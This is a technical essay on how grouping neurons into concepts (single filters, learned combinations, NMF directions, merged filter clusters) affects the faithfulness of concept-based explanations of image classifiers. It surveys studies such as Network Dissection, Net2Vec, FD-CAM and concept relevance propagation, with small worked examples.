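# How the grouping of neurons into concepts affects the faithfulness of neural network explanations

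## What a concept, a grouping and a faithful explanation are

A neural network that classifies images passes each picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and the final layer turns the last list into one score per class. Each position in a list is a unit, or neuron. Most image experiments in this field use convolutional networks, where a unit is a filter (or channel), a small pattern detector that the network slides across the picture. The network eventually averages each filter's responses into one number. A single layer can have thousands of units, too many for a person to examine one by one.

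A concept-based explanation replaces the long list with a short one. It describes a decision using a few internal items, called concepts, that a person may recognise as stripes, a wheel or grass. Researchers took up the idea because heatmaps over the pixels, the older kind of explanation, show where in a picture the evidence lies but not what the network found there.

A grouping is the rule that determines which units make up which concept. Applying different groupings to the same network and the same picture can produce different explanations, and one may reflect the network's computation much better than another.

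### Cutting the network in two

We can split the classifier into two parts, f = g∘h. The lower part, h, maps an input x to the activation vector a = h(x) at a chosen layer, with one number per unit. The upper part, g, computes the output from a. The split leaves the network unchanged and only determines where the explanation starts. The concepts have to account for what g does with a, while h stays unexplained.

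Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods for image classifiers share two steps. The first step is grouping. To explain the class "rabbit", one feeds the network many pictures of rabbits, collects the activation vectors and finds a few directions v₁, …, vₖ in activation space, so that each activation vector is roughly a weighted sum u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ. Most methods do this by factorising the matrix of activations, under constraints that differ between methods. Each direction is a concept, and its coefficient uᵢ measures how strongly the concept is present in a given picture. The second step, attribution, scores each concept for its effect on the output. The simplest way is to set uᵢ to zero, run g on what remains and record how far the class score falls. Another is to multiply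 uᵢ by the gradient of the score with respect to uᵢ.

Confusing the two steps is an easy mistake. In Fel and colleagues' example of a St Bernard on a lawn, a "grass" concept may be indispensable for describing the activations but play no part in the network's classification of the dog as a St Bernard.

Many experiments cut the network at the penultimate layer, the last hidden one. Only pooling and a linear classifier follow it, so the logit, a class's score before it is converted into a probability, is a·w + b, where w holds the class's weights and b is a constant. One can therefore compute a concept's effect on the output exactly, without approximating g, a shortcut that is unavailable at earlier layers.

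### From single units to subspaces

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey covering vision and language, sorts methods by whether they tie a concept to one neuron or to a whole layer. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) uses a finer scale, in which each type of grouping drops a restriction of the previous type.

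The strictest rule makes every unit its own concept, so the concepts are the coordinate axes of activation space. A slightly looser rule allows a concept to be any mixture of units, as long as the concepts are at right angles to one another. Principal component analysis (PCA) produces concepts of this sort by finding the orthogonal directions of greatest variance.

Vielhaben and colleagues see no reason to require concepts to be orthogonal, because nothing in a network's training pushes related concepts, such as the parts of an animal, to be orthogonal. Without that requirement, a concept can be any direction. The concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues (2018) is an example. To find the direction for "stripes", as Lee and colleagues describe the method, one collects activations for pictures with and without stripes, trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, and takes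 the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

Finally, a concept may be a subspace of two or more dimensions, and different concepts may have different numbers of dimensions. A cluster of filters merged into one concept is a special case. The concept is then the subspace that those filters' axes span, so it has several dimensions but is still tied to particular units.

Vielhaben and colleagues argue that subspaces allow the most faithful concepts, since they can capture any linear structure in the layer. In one sense this must be right, because a looser rule still permits everything that a tighter one does. But a looser rule also allows more to be lumped together in one concept. The entire layer is itself a subspace, and an explanation with that as its only concept explains nothing.

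### One decision under three groupings

A layer with two filters is enough to show the effect of the choice. Suppose that for some picture the activations are a = (3, 1), the class weights are w = (1, −2) and the constant b is zero. The logit is then 3·1 + 1·(−2) = 1.

| Grouping | Concepts | How a splits | Contributions to the logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single filters | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) | 3 and −2 | 1 |
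| Arbitrary directions | (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 1·(1, 1) + 2·(1, 0) | −1 and 2 | 1 |
| One merged concept | the whole plane | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |

When the filters are explained separately, one contributes strongly for the class and the other fairly strongly against it. With the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0), both contributions are smaller. When the filters are merged, the explanation shows a single mild contribution for the class, and a reader cannot tell that two larger effects nearly cancelled.

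All three sums equal 1 because, if a = u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ holds exactly, then a·w = u₁(v₁·w) + … + uₖ(vₖ·w), whatever the directions are. The contributions add up to the output for every exact grouping, so their sum cannot be evidence for one over another.

The direction (1, 0), which is the first filter, appears under two of the groupings in the table. Its contribution is 3 when it is paired with the second filter, but 2 when it is paired with (1, 1), because (1, 1) accounts for part of the first filter's activation. A concept's importance therefore depends on which other concepts are in the explanation, even when the concept, the network and the picture stay the same. Whether (1, 1) should count as a single concept depends on facts that are not in the sum, such as whether the two filters' activations rise together across many pictures.

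### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

Single units are convenient to use as concepts because they already exist in the network and don't have to be fitted. But many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. A network can develop such units in more than one way.

The best-known route is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input that the network keeps track of) than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the account that later work builds on. In this account, each feature has its own direction in activation space. A layer with n units can have only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use them all, but with some interference, because a reading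 along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. When features are sparse, meaning that most inputs contain few of them, they are rarely active together, so there is little interference.

They demonstrated this on small networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

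*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three features represented in two dimensions. The features' directions are 120° apart, with the first along unit 1. Unit 1 therefore responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them, so neither unit represents a single feature. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the reading is t along its own direction and −t/2 along the other two. A ReLU, a standard operation in these networks that sets negative values to zero, removes this interference completely. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their directions sum to zero. The layer's state is then the same as for an empty input, and no method can tell the two apart.

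Polysemantic units can also arise without crowding. If two features each align with one unit, rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each unit respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and require that a single decoder can recover the features to within a stated tolerance. Their definition does not depend on what individual units respond to. Elhage and colleagues add that because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, it makes features more likely to align with units but does not guarantee it.

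This distinction affects which grouping can work. If rotation is the only problem, a suitable set of orthogonal directions can solve it. A layer in superposition has more features than any orthogonal set has members, so the grouping needs overlapping directions, and more of them than there are units. Even when the concept is known, a linear readout of it can fail. Shi and colleagues consider two sparse yes-or-no features stored in one dimension as their difference, f₁ − f₂. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are.

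Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and their caution has proved justified. Unlike the features of a toy model, which the researcher chooses, those of a trained network are unknown. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers have to hypothesise and estimate the directions before they can apply the definition.

### Faithfulness and interpretability

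Interpretability is how clear an explanation is to people, and researchers measure it by studying people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's computation, regardless of what people make of it. An explanation can therefore be clear and still misdescribe the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep such criteria separate. They also wanted faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, because no explanation may be able to meet a yes-or-no standard.

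Improving one of the two properties tends to worsen the other. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) describe a trade-off in which simplifying an explanation for the reader makes it less accurate about the model. A grouping is such a simplification, because five concepts that stand in for two thousand units have to leave something out.

There is less agreement on how much a faithful explanation must get right. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels. At one level, functional substitution, the network still behaves the same when a reconstruction from the features replaces the layer's activations. At the top level, mechanistic faithfulness, the explanation also predicts what the network would do, internally and in its output, in altered situations it was not fitted to. An explanation can pass the substitution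 test without being mechanistically faithful. Most measures in the concept literature compare outputs, so a good score is evidence about how the concepts affect the output and weaker evidence about mechanism.

### Deletion, insertion and correlation

The most common tests of faithfulness were first applied to pixels. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gradually removed pixels from a picture, starting with the most important according to the explanation, and plotted the probability of the class. A steep fall, which gives a small area under the curve, is evidence that the explanation is faithful. Their insertion test adds pixels instead, so a fast rise and a large area are better.

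Fel and colleagues carried both tests over to concepts. In concept deletion one sets the coefficients uᵢ to zero one after another, from the most important concept down, and records the output of g each time. Concept insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores them. (Fel and colleagues write that concepts enter in increasing order of importance. This is presumably a slip, since a large area rewards a good ranking only if the most important concept enters first.)

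On the two-filter layer, deletion takes the logit from 1 to −2 to 0 when the concepts are single filters, from 1 to −1 to 0 with the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0), and from 1 to 0 with the merged concept. The area under the curve is smallest for the filters and largest for the merged concept, although every attribution in the table is exact. Comparing groupings by deletion therefore doesn't separate how well the concepts are ranked from the effect of the grouping itself. Vielhaben and colleagues note that deletion favours large concepts when it masks regions of the image, because a single concept covering the entire object gives the sharpest possible fall but adds nothing to an ordinary heatmap. Critics also object that deletion can produce activations unlike any that occur on real data.

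The correlation measure μFidelity looks at the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Fel and colleagues took it from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, who proposed faithfulness as a criterion beside low sensitivity and low complexity. One draws random sets S of m concepts, deletes each set and compares the drop in the output with the total importance φ that the explanation gave to the set:

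μFidelity = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S , g(u) − g(u with uᵢ = 0 for every i in S) )

Here corr is the Pearson correlation across the sets, and 1 is the best value. In the two-filter layer, removing one concept lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, so both two-concept groupings score 1. If the filters are merged into one concept, there is nothing to correlate. When only a linear classifier follows the layer, μFidelity can detect a bad attribution method, but it can't help choose between groupings whose contributions are all exact.

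Tests of this family can also contradict one another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of three established criteria for explanations in terms of input features can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, closely resemble insertion and deletion. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when the model receives only the selected features, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those features are removed.

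Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently even when neither test contains an error. Suppose a model's score is 0.8 if a text contains either of the words A and B, plus 0.2 if it contains C, and take a text with all three. An explanation that names only A does well on sufficiency, because A alone yields 0.8, but it scores zero on comprehensiveness, because removing A while B remains doesn't change the score. An explanation that names only C does much worse on sufficiency, since C alone yields 0.2, and better on comprehensiveness, since removing C lowers the score by 0.2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open choices such as which test to use, and that evaluators have to justify their choice by how the explanation will be used.

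### Completeness and surrogates

Completeness has two related senses. In the strict sense, used in the table above, the concepts' contributions sum to the model's output, apart from the constant b. Vielhaben and colleagues guarantee this for any set of concepts by adding a remainder concept, which holds everything in the layer orthogonal to the others. In the looser sense, completeness is the share of the output that the concepts account for without the remainder. Vielhaben and colleagues measure this share as η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|², where w is the vector of class weights and w⊥ is the part of it that lies in the remainder. An η of 1 means that the concepts, without the remainder, cover every direction that affects the class score.

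Kumar and Ahuja measure faithfulness by comparing outputs. They define a surrogate s, a function that computes the model's output from the explanation E(x) alone. Faithfulness is the distance d(f(x), s(E(x))) between the true output and the surrogate's, accumulated over inputs, and a smaller distance is better. This measure depends heavily on the choice of s. One option is to rebuild the activation vector from the concepts and run it through g, but this doesn't use the importance scores, so errors in those scores don't affect the distance. Another is to sum the concept coefficients, weighted by their importances. Kumar and Ahuja prefer the weighted sum because the surrogate represents the calculation a reader would have to do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction.

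The rebuilding surrogate also shows why judging concepts by how well they reconstruct a layer can be misleading. If we keep only the direction (1, 1), the closest reconstruction of a = (3, 1) is (2, 2). (The coefficient is 2 here, rather than 1 as in the table, because no other direction contributes to the reconstruction.) The squared length of (2, 2) is 8 and that of a is 10, so the reconstruction retains 80% of the squared length. But its logit is 2·1 + 2·(−2) = −2, while the true logit is 1, so the surrogate gets the sign wrong.

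The reconstruction left out the vector (1, −1), which is short but points in almost the same direction as the class weights w and contributes 3 to the logit. Adding it back as a remainder gives −2 + 3 = 1, which makes the sum complete in the strict sense, but the largest contribution then comes from the unnamed part. The score η reflects this problem, since the direction (1, 1) covers only 10% of the squared length of w. Keeping the direction (1, −1) instead would have retained only 20% of the activation, but with an η of 90% and a logit of 3. That logit is still off by 2, but it has the right sign and is closer to the true value than the logit from the reconstruction that retained more of the activation.

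## Single filters compared with combinations of filters

The simplest grouping treats every filter as its own concept. Naming such a concept requires finding out what the filter responds to, a step that *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated.

### Matching filters to labelled regions

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and object parts. Most labels are pixel by pixel, so they mark which region of an image a concept occupies.

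For each filter k, one first finds the threshold Tₖ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. One then enlarges the filter's activation map to the size of the picture and keeps the positions above the threshold, which gives a mask Mₖ. To compare the mask with the region L_c that carries the label c, one divides the area they share by the area they cover together, a score known as intersection over union (IoU):

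IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

The sums run over the pictures. A score of 1 means the mask and region coincide everywhere, and 0 means they never overlap. A filter counts as a detector for c if the score exceeds 0.04, and it is named after its highest-scoring concept.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that an IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share less than 8% of their area, and even the best published examples reach only about 0.3. But the mask limits the score because it covers only 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a filter that responds to nothing else still can't score much above 0.1. A low IoU may mean that the filter responds to other things, or only that it misses most of the concept.

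Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters are special or whether any direction in activation space would match human labels as well. They took the 256 filters of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the filters. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Filters do therefore line up with human concepts much more often than random mixtures do. (Mixtures chosen to fit a concept are another matter.)

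The same experiment shows why overlap with labels can't be used to measure faithfulness. The rotation removed most of the matches to human concepts, but if the upper part of the network first undoes the rotation, the network's outputs are exactly the same as before.

### Removing filters

Evidence about how a network computes its output has to come from interventions. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set filters to zero in VGG16, a classifier they had trained on 365 kinds of scene. The four filters that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The full network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Removing those four of the layer's 512 filters lowered accuracy to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, but keeping only those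 20 left it at 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's own top 20 filters lowered accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 percentage points.

Removing the 20 ski-resort filters barely changed accuracy over all the classes together (53.3% before, 52.6% after), but an average over hundreds of classes can easily hide an effect on one of them. This bears on an earlier dispute about whether highly selective filters are worth studying. Ablation experiments had suggested that filters highly selective for one class may even harm performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that selectivity is a reasonably good predictor of a filter's importance for specific classes.

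These results show that the network depends on particular filters, but the experiments tested no other grouping, so they can't establish whether single filters are the right unit for representing concepts. A class that needs about 20 filters at once is a reason to study filters in combination.

### Net2Vec: learned combinations against the best filter

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single filters with combinations of filters, mainly on AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each Broden concept, they found the single filter that matched it best, then learned weights to combine all the filters in the layer. They scored both on held-out images.

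They used two tasks. In segmentation, the aim is to mark the pixels that belong to the concept, and the combined prediction is

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

The bracket equals 1 where filter k's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Pixels with values above ½ count as part of the concept. Classification only determines whether the concept occurs in the picture, and its weights apply to each filter's average activation.

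Combinations of filters did better on average than single filters in every layer, for both segmentation and classification. For segmentation, the learned combination matched or beat the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the fifth. For classification, the share stayed between 85% and just over 90%. A single filter is a combination in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so combinations should win whenever the training works. The failures seem to come from poor training. In the fifth layer, the combination lost at classification on 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training pictures. In segmentation, many of the concepts on which it lost were very small objects.

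The number of filters a concept needs is more informative than whether combinations outperform single filters. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights, retrained, and looked for when adding more stopped helping. In the fifth layer, which has 256 filters, segmentation performance peaked at about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed about 15 filters for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories.

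Colours also gave the most striking gain, with combinations outperforming single filters by up to four times. This figure must refer to segmentation, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy in a balanced yes-or-no task, so accuracy can at most double. Some of the gain probably comes from the scoring. Every pixel in Broden carries one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers a large area, while one filter's mask covers very little. Adding up the masks of many filters therefore raises the score even if each filter already detects that colour well. Scores for colours kept improving up to 128 filters, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out that the network really spreads colour over many filters.

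One filter also often serves several concepts. Filter 66 in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In segmentation, about 15% of the first-layer filters were each the best available match for at least 20 concepts. Naming a filter after its top match would leave out all the others.

Fong and Vedaldi also object to naming filters by the pictures that activate them most, because those pictures can make a filter look more reliable than it is. On many pictures of dogs, the best "dog" filter doesn't reach its threshold anywhere, so its IoU there is zero.

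Net2Vec gives good evidence that information about a concept is spread over several filters. It provides little evidence about faithfulness, because the learned weights depend only on the activations and the human labels. In the split f = g∘h, the experiment never runs g, the rest of the network, so it doesn't show whether g uses that information.

### A recognition test with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single filters with combinations of filters by testing people. They drew 80 filters from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 80 from 11 layers of VGG16, both trained on ImageNet.

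To find a combination to compare with each filter, Colin and colleagues took the 300 pictures that activated the filter most and factorised the whole layer's activations on them into ten directions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in the directions or the coefficients, so the parts can only be added together. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 pictures. They decided against choosing at random, because some of the ten may capture only noise, and against choosing the direction most important to the prediction, because the filters had not been selected for importance.

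This pairs each filter with one NMF direction from the same layer, fitted to the same pictures. The two may have little else in common, and the chosen direction may give the filter itself only a small weight.

In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures on the right of the screen that strongly activated the concept, nine contrasting pictures on the left, and two more in the middle. The task was to pick the middle picture that belonged with those on the right. This is easy if the pictures on the right share a clear pattern; otherwise accuracy should be close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each participant did 40 trials, all with filters or all with NMF directions.

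People can succeed at this kind of test without finding the pattern. If one of the middle pictures shows a monkey and the pictures on the left show similar animals, a participant can rule out the monkey and answer correctly even if the filter's pattern remains unclear. For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting pictures from classes as close as possible to those of the pictures on the right.

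They recruited 481 people and analysed the data of 392 across the three experiments.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | NMF directions | Single filters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50 | 133 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| II: ResNet50, contrast pictures from similar classes | 130 | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| III: VGG16 | 129 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

The advantage of NMF directions over single filters grew with depth. Colin and colleagues report two correlations between a layer's depth and accuracy, which are 0.35 and 0.38 for NMF directions and 0.09 and 0.24 for filters. These correlations are modest, and even single filters were readable enough that more than three in four answers were correct.

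The grouping also affected which network looked easier to understand. ResNet50 in the second experiment and VGG16 in the third scored about the same with single filters (76.2% and 77.1%), but ResNet50 scored higher with NMF directions (85.1% compared with 81.5%).

Colin and colleagues connect this to how closely the directions align with individual filters. Their alignment score is 1 for a direction that lies along one filter and 0 for a direction spread evenly over all of them, and it averages 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 filters, a direction spread evenly over 195 of them would score 0.40, and one spread over 166 would score 0.45, so the directions in both networks are broad mixtures of filters. In the published abstract, they describe ResNet50's lower score as consistent with "potentially more superposed" representations. That caution is warranted because rotating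 the features, without any superposition, would also lower the score.

Directions are easier to recognise in some networks than in others. In the 2026 follow-up *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre asked 228 people to locate concepts in new pictures. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active directions out of thousands. Across six vision transformers, a newer type of image network, scores ranged from 71% to 86%, with chance at 50%. The study did not test single neurons, so it can't extend the comparison between neurons and directions to these networks.

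All of these results concern interpretability. Participants judged whether the images that most strongly activate a concept look alike, and the images for a direction can all look alike even if that direction doesn't affect any of the network's outputs.

### How much each concept contributes to the decision

Colin and colleagues made one comparison that involves the output. To estimate how much each filter and each NMF direction contributes to the class score, they took pictures that strongly activate it and multiplied its activation by the gradient of that score.

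In ResNet50, filters and NMF directions did not differ significantly in their influence on the network's decision (t(77) = 0.93, p = 0.36), even though this was the network where combinations had their largest advantage with people. In VGG16, the NMF directions had slightly more influence (t(76) = 3.34, p = 0.001).

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2024, Colin and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion. They measured how much the class score fell on average when they removed a concept, and reported that the network relied significantly more on the NMF directions in every block of layers except the earliest. The current version uses the gradient instead, and its results no longer support that claim for ResNet50. The change of measure may be the reason, but other parts of the study also changed.

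The comparison pairs one direction with one filter, so the number of concepts is equal, but the number of units is not, because a direction can draw on a hundred filters or more. The degrees of freedom imply 78 pairs in ResNet50 and 77 in VGG16, out of 80 each. The contributions of the filters in a mixture add up when they push the class score the same way and partly cancel when they push it opposite ways. In the two-filter layer of the previous section, the single filters had larger contributions than the mixed directions but were no more faithful.

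A high contribution shows that the network uses a concept, which must be true for an explanation to cite that concept as a cause, but it doesn't show that the explanation as a whole is accurate. Testing that accuracy would require comparing sets of concepts of the same size, such as ten directions and ten filters, and measuring how much of the output each set accounts for.

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions that PCA finds. The components gave more complete explanations on two quantitative measures, and participants in a user study found them more interpretable. When completeness means the share of the activations' variance captured, the components must do at least as well, because the first k principal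 components capture at least as much variance as any k orthogonal directions, including any k neurons. The components also strongly affected the network's function, which is a more telling result because high variance alone doesn't guarantee it.

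## Merging whole filters that respond alike

Net2Vec and factorisations such as NMF let a concept draw on a fraction of every filter in a layer. A simpler method keeps each filter whole and sorts the filters into sets, each of which counts as one concept. Researchers usually group filters that respond to the same things. Merging them shortens the explanation and can correct an error that arises when researchers test filters one at a time.

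### What single-filter removal misses

Suppose a network's output is min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two filters. When both activations are 1, the output is 1. Removing either filter sets its activation to 0 but leaves the output at 1, so single-filter removal gives each filter a score of zero. An explanation based on these scores would treat both filters as irrelevant, although the output depends entirely on them. Removing both reduces the output to 0, so treating them as one concept gives that concept the correct score of 1.

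Separate scores can also overstate the filters' combined effect. Suppose the output is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both filters output 1. Removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so each filter scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. Merging the filters corrects the total here too, but the explanation no longer shows how each one contributes.

Neither error can affect the logits at the penultimate layer, because a linear classifier adds up its inputs. Both can occur at earlier layers, or at the penultimate layer if one measures the class probability, which levels off near 1.

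Trained networks contain redundant neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons in a language model that handle the word "an" before a vowel. The experimenters switched off the other neurons in the same layers, except those that are always on. Removing any one of the six then left the predictions close to the original ones, with a divergence of 0.06 to 0.07, where 0 means identical predictions. But in another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Belonging to a group therefore doesn't show that a neuron is replaceable.

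*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a case where the redundancy spans many units. Removing one unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). Removing the direction that carries this distinction across all the units had 148 times the effect of removing a random direction of the same length.

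The results also depend on how neurons are removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

### Switching similar filters together: FD-CAM

*FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this reasoning to class activation maps. A class activation map is a heatmap made by adding up the activation maps of a layer's filters, each weighted by the filter's importance to the class. An earlier method, Ablation-CAM, finds the weights by switching off one filter at a time. Li and colleagues objected that the class score may hardly change if other filters still respond to the same features.

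For each filter k, they form a group Gₖ of the filters whose activation maps on the current picture most resemble the map of k. They compare maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, whatever their strength. The group takes the top 5%, or about 25 filters in a layer of 512. The score for filter k is then

sₖ = ½ · [ ( f(x) − f(x with Gₖ off) ) + f(x with only Gₖ on) ]

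The first term is how much the class score falls when the whole group is turned off, and the second is the class score the group can produce without the rest of the layer. They resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, applied to a group of filters. In the min(1, x₁ + x₂) example, both terms equal 1 for either filter, so each filter scores 1 instead of 0. The scores add up to 2 because each one counts the effect of the whole group. The scores can serve as weights in a heatmap, but they aren't shares of the output.

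Li and colleagues then rescale sₖ to between 0 and 1, and do the same to αₖ, the gradient-based weight from another method, Grad-CAM. The final weight is αₖ · exp(sₖ) − 0.5.

They tested the heatmaps on VGG16 with 2,000 ImageNet pictures, deleting or inserting 3.6% of the picture's area at each step. They also tested two reduced versions of their method, which separate the effect of grouping from that of the second term.

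| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 0.5502 | 0.1013 | 0.4489 |
| FD-CAM, no groups, switching off only | 0.5260 | 0.1084 | 0.4176 |
| FD-CAM, groups, switching off only | 0.5396 | 0.1020 | 0.4376 |
| FD-CAM, complete | 0.5534 | 0.1001 | 0.4533 |

Grouping raised the method's combined score by 0.020, and switching groups on as well as off raised it by another 0.016. The complete method only narrowly beat Ablation-CAM, which ablates single filters, and Group-CAM had a better deletion score (0.0921). The version that only switched groups off did worse than Ablation-CAM, so grouping alone wasn't enough to beat single-filter ablation.

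The gap was much wider in a test of whether the map's hottest point falls on an object of the right class. FD-CAM succeeded 83.7% of the time and Ablation-CAM 58.2%. But Grad-CAM, which uses gradients but doesn't group filters, reached 81.2%, so most of the gap probably comes from the gradients.

These tests all evaluate the heatmap, which doesn't show the reader the groups, so they give no direct evidence that the groups would make faithful concepts. The groups may not, because a filter that resembles important filters gets their score even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the output equals the first filter's activation, x₁, and the second filter always fires with the first. If x₁ is 1, switching off the pair takes the output from 1 to 0, so both filters score 1. In this case, removing one filter at a time gives the correct scores, 1 for the first filter and 0 for the second.

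### Similar responses, different uses

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that filters that fire on similar patterns can count for a class in one case and against it in another, which is a more serious problem. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score backwards through the network as a quantity called relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its total, the inputs receive 6 and 2.

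CRP restricts this flow. At a chosen layer, only selected filters pass their relevance on:

R(i ← j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ if j belongs to a selected filter, and 0 otherwise

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is input i's contribution to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions over all inputs. Selecting one filter produces a heatmap of the parts of the image through which that filter affected the class score. The heatmap's values add up to the filter's contribution, which may be negative.

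Achtibat and colleagues also used cosine similarity between activation maps to find filters that might be redundant. They averaged the similarity over sets of reference pictures for both filters, whereas FD-CAM compares filters only on the picture it is explaining. In a late layer of VGG-16, they found a cluster around filter 446 whose members all respond to buttons or small tiles, including laptop keys, telephone keys, dials and roofing shingles. A person looking at these pictures could easily merge the filters into one "button" concept.

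Achtibat and colleagues then ran CRP on four filters of the cluster, using pictures of remote controls and laptops. On a given picture, the four filters had partly similar activation maps but differed in relevance.

| Filter | Typical pattern | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | mostly positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
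| 446 | both round and angular buttons | none | weakly negative or none |

Filter 446 was highly relevant to a third class, "typewriter keyboard". If we merged the four filters, the positive and negative contributions would partly cancel, as they did in the two-filter layer with one merged concept. The explanation would show that buttons have a modest effect on the class, even though the network uses the kind of button to tell the classes apart.

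Most of the four filters' activation is shared, and a similarity measure detects this shared part. The network's decision between the two classes depends on the smaller part in which the filters differ. The reconstruction that kept 80% of the activation's squared length but got the sign of the logit wrong had the same problem.

Even a single filter can have different uses. Filter 361, in another VGG-16 layer, responds to thin white strokes. The network uses it to detect watermarks in pictures of safes, a shortcut unrelated to the safes themselves, but also to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. A group of filters that makes sense for one class may therefore not make sense for another.

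The button cluster is only one example, and its evidence comes from relevance scores, not from removing filters. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) compared overlap and use more systematically in three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For each filter, they measured how strongly it captures variation in its input and how much its activations overlap with those of other filters in the layer. They also measured how much the filter's activation reveals about the margin by which the correct class wins. Before training, input capture and information about the margin were strongly correlated, at about 0.7 in two of the networks. After training, the average correlation within a layer was 0.012.

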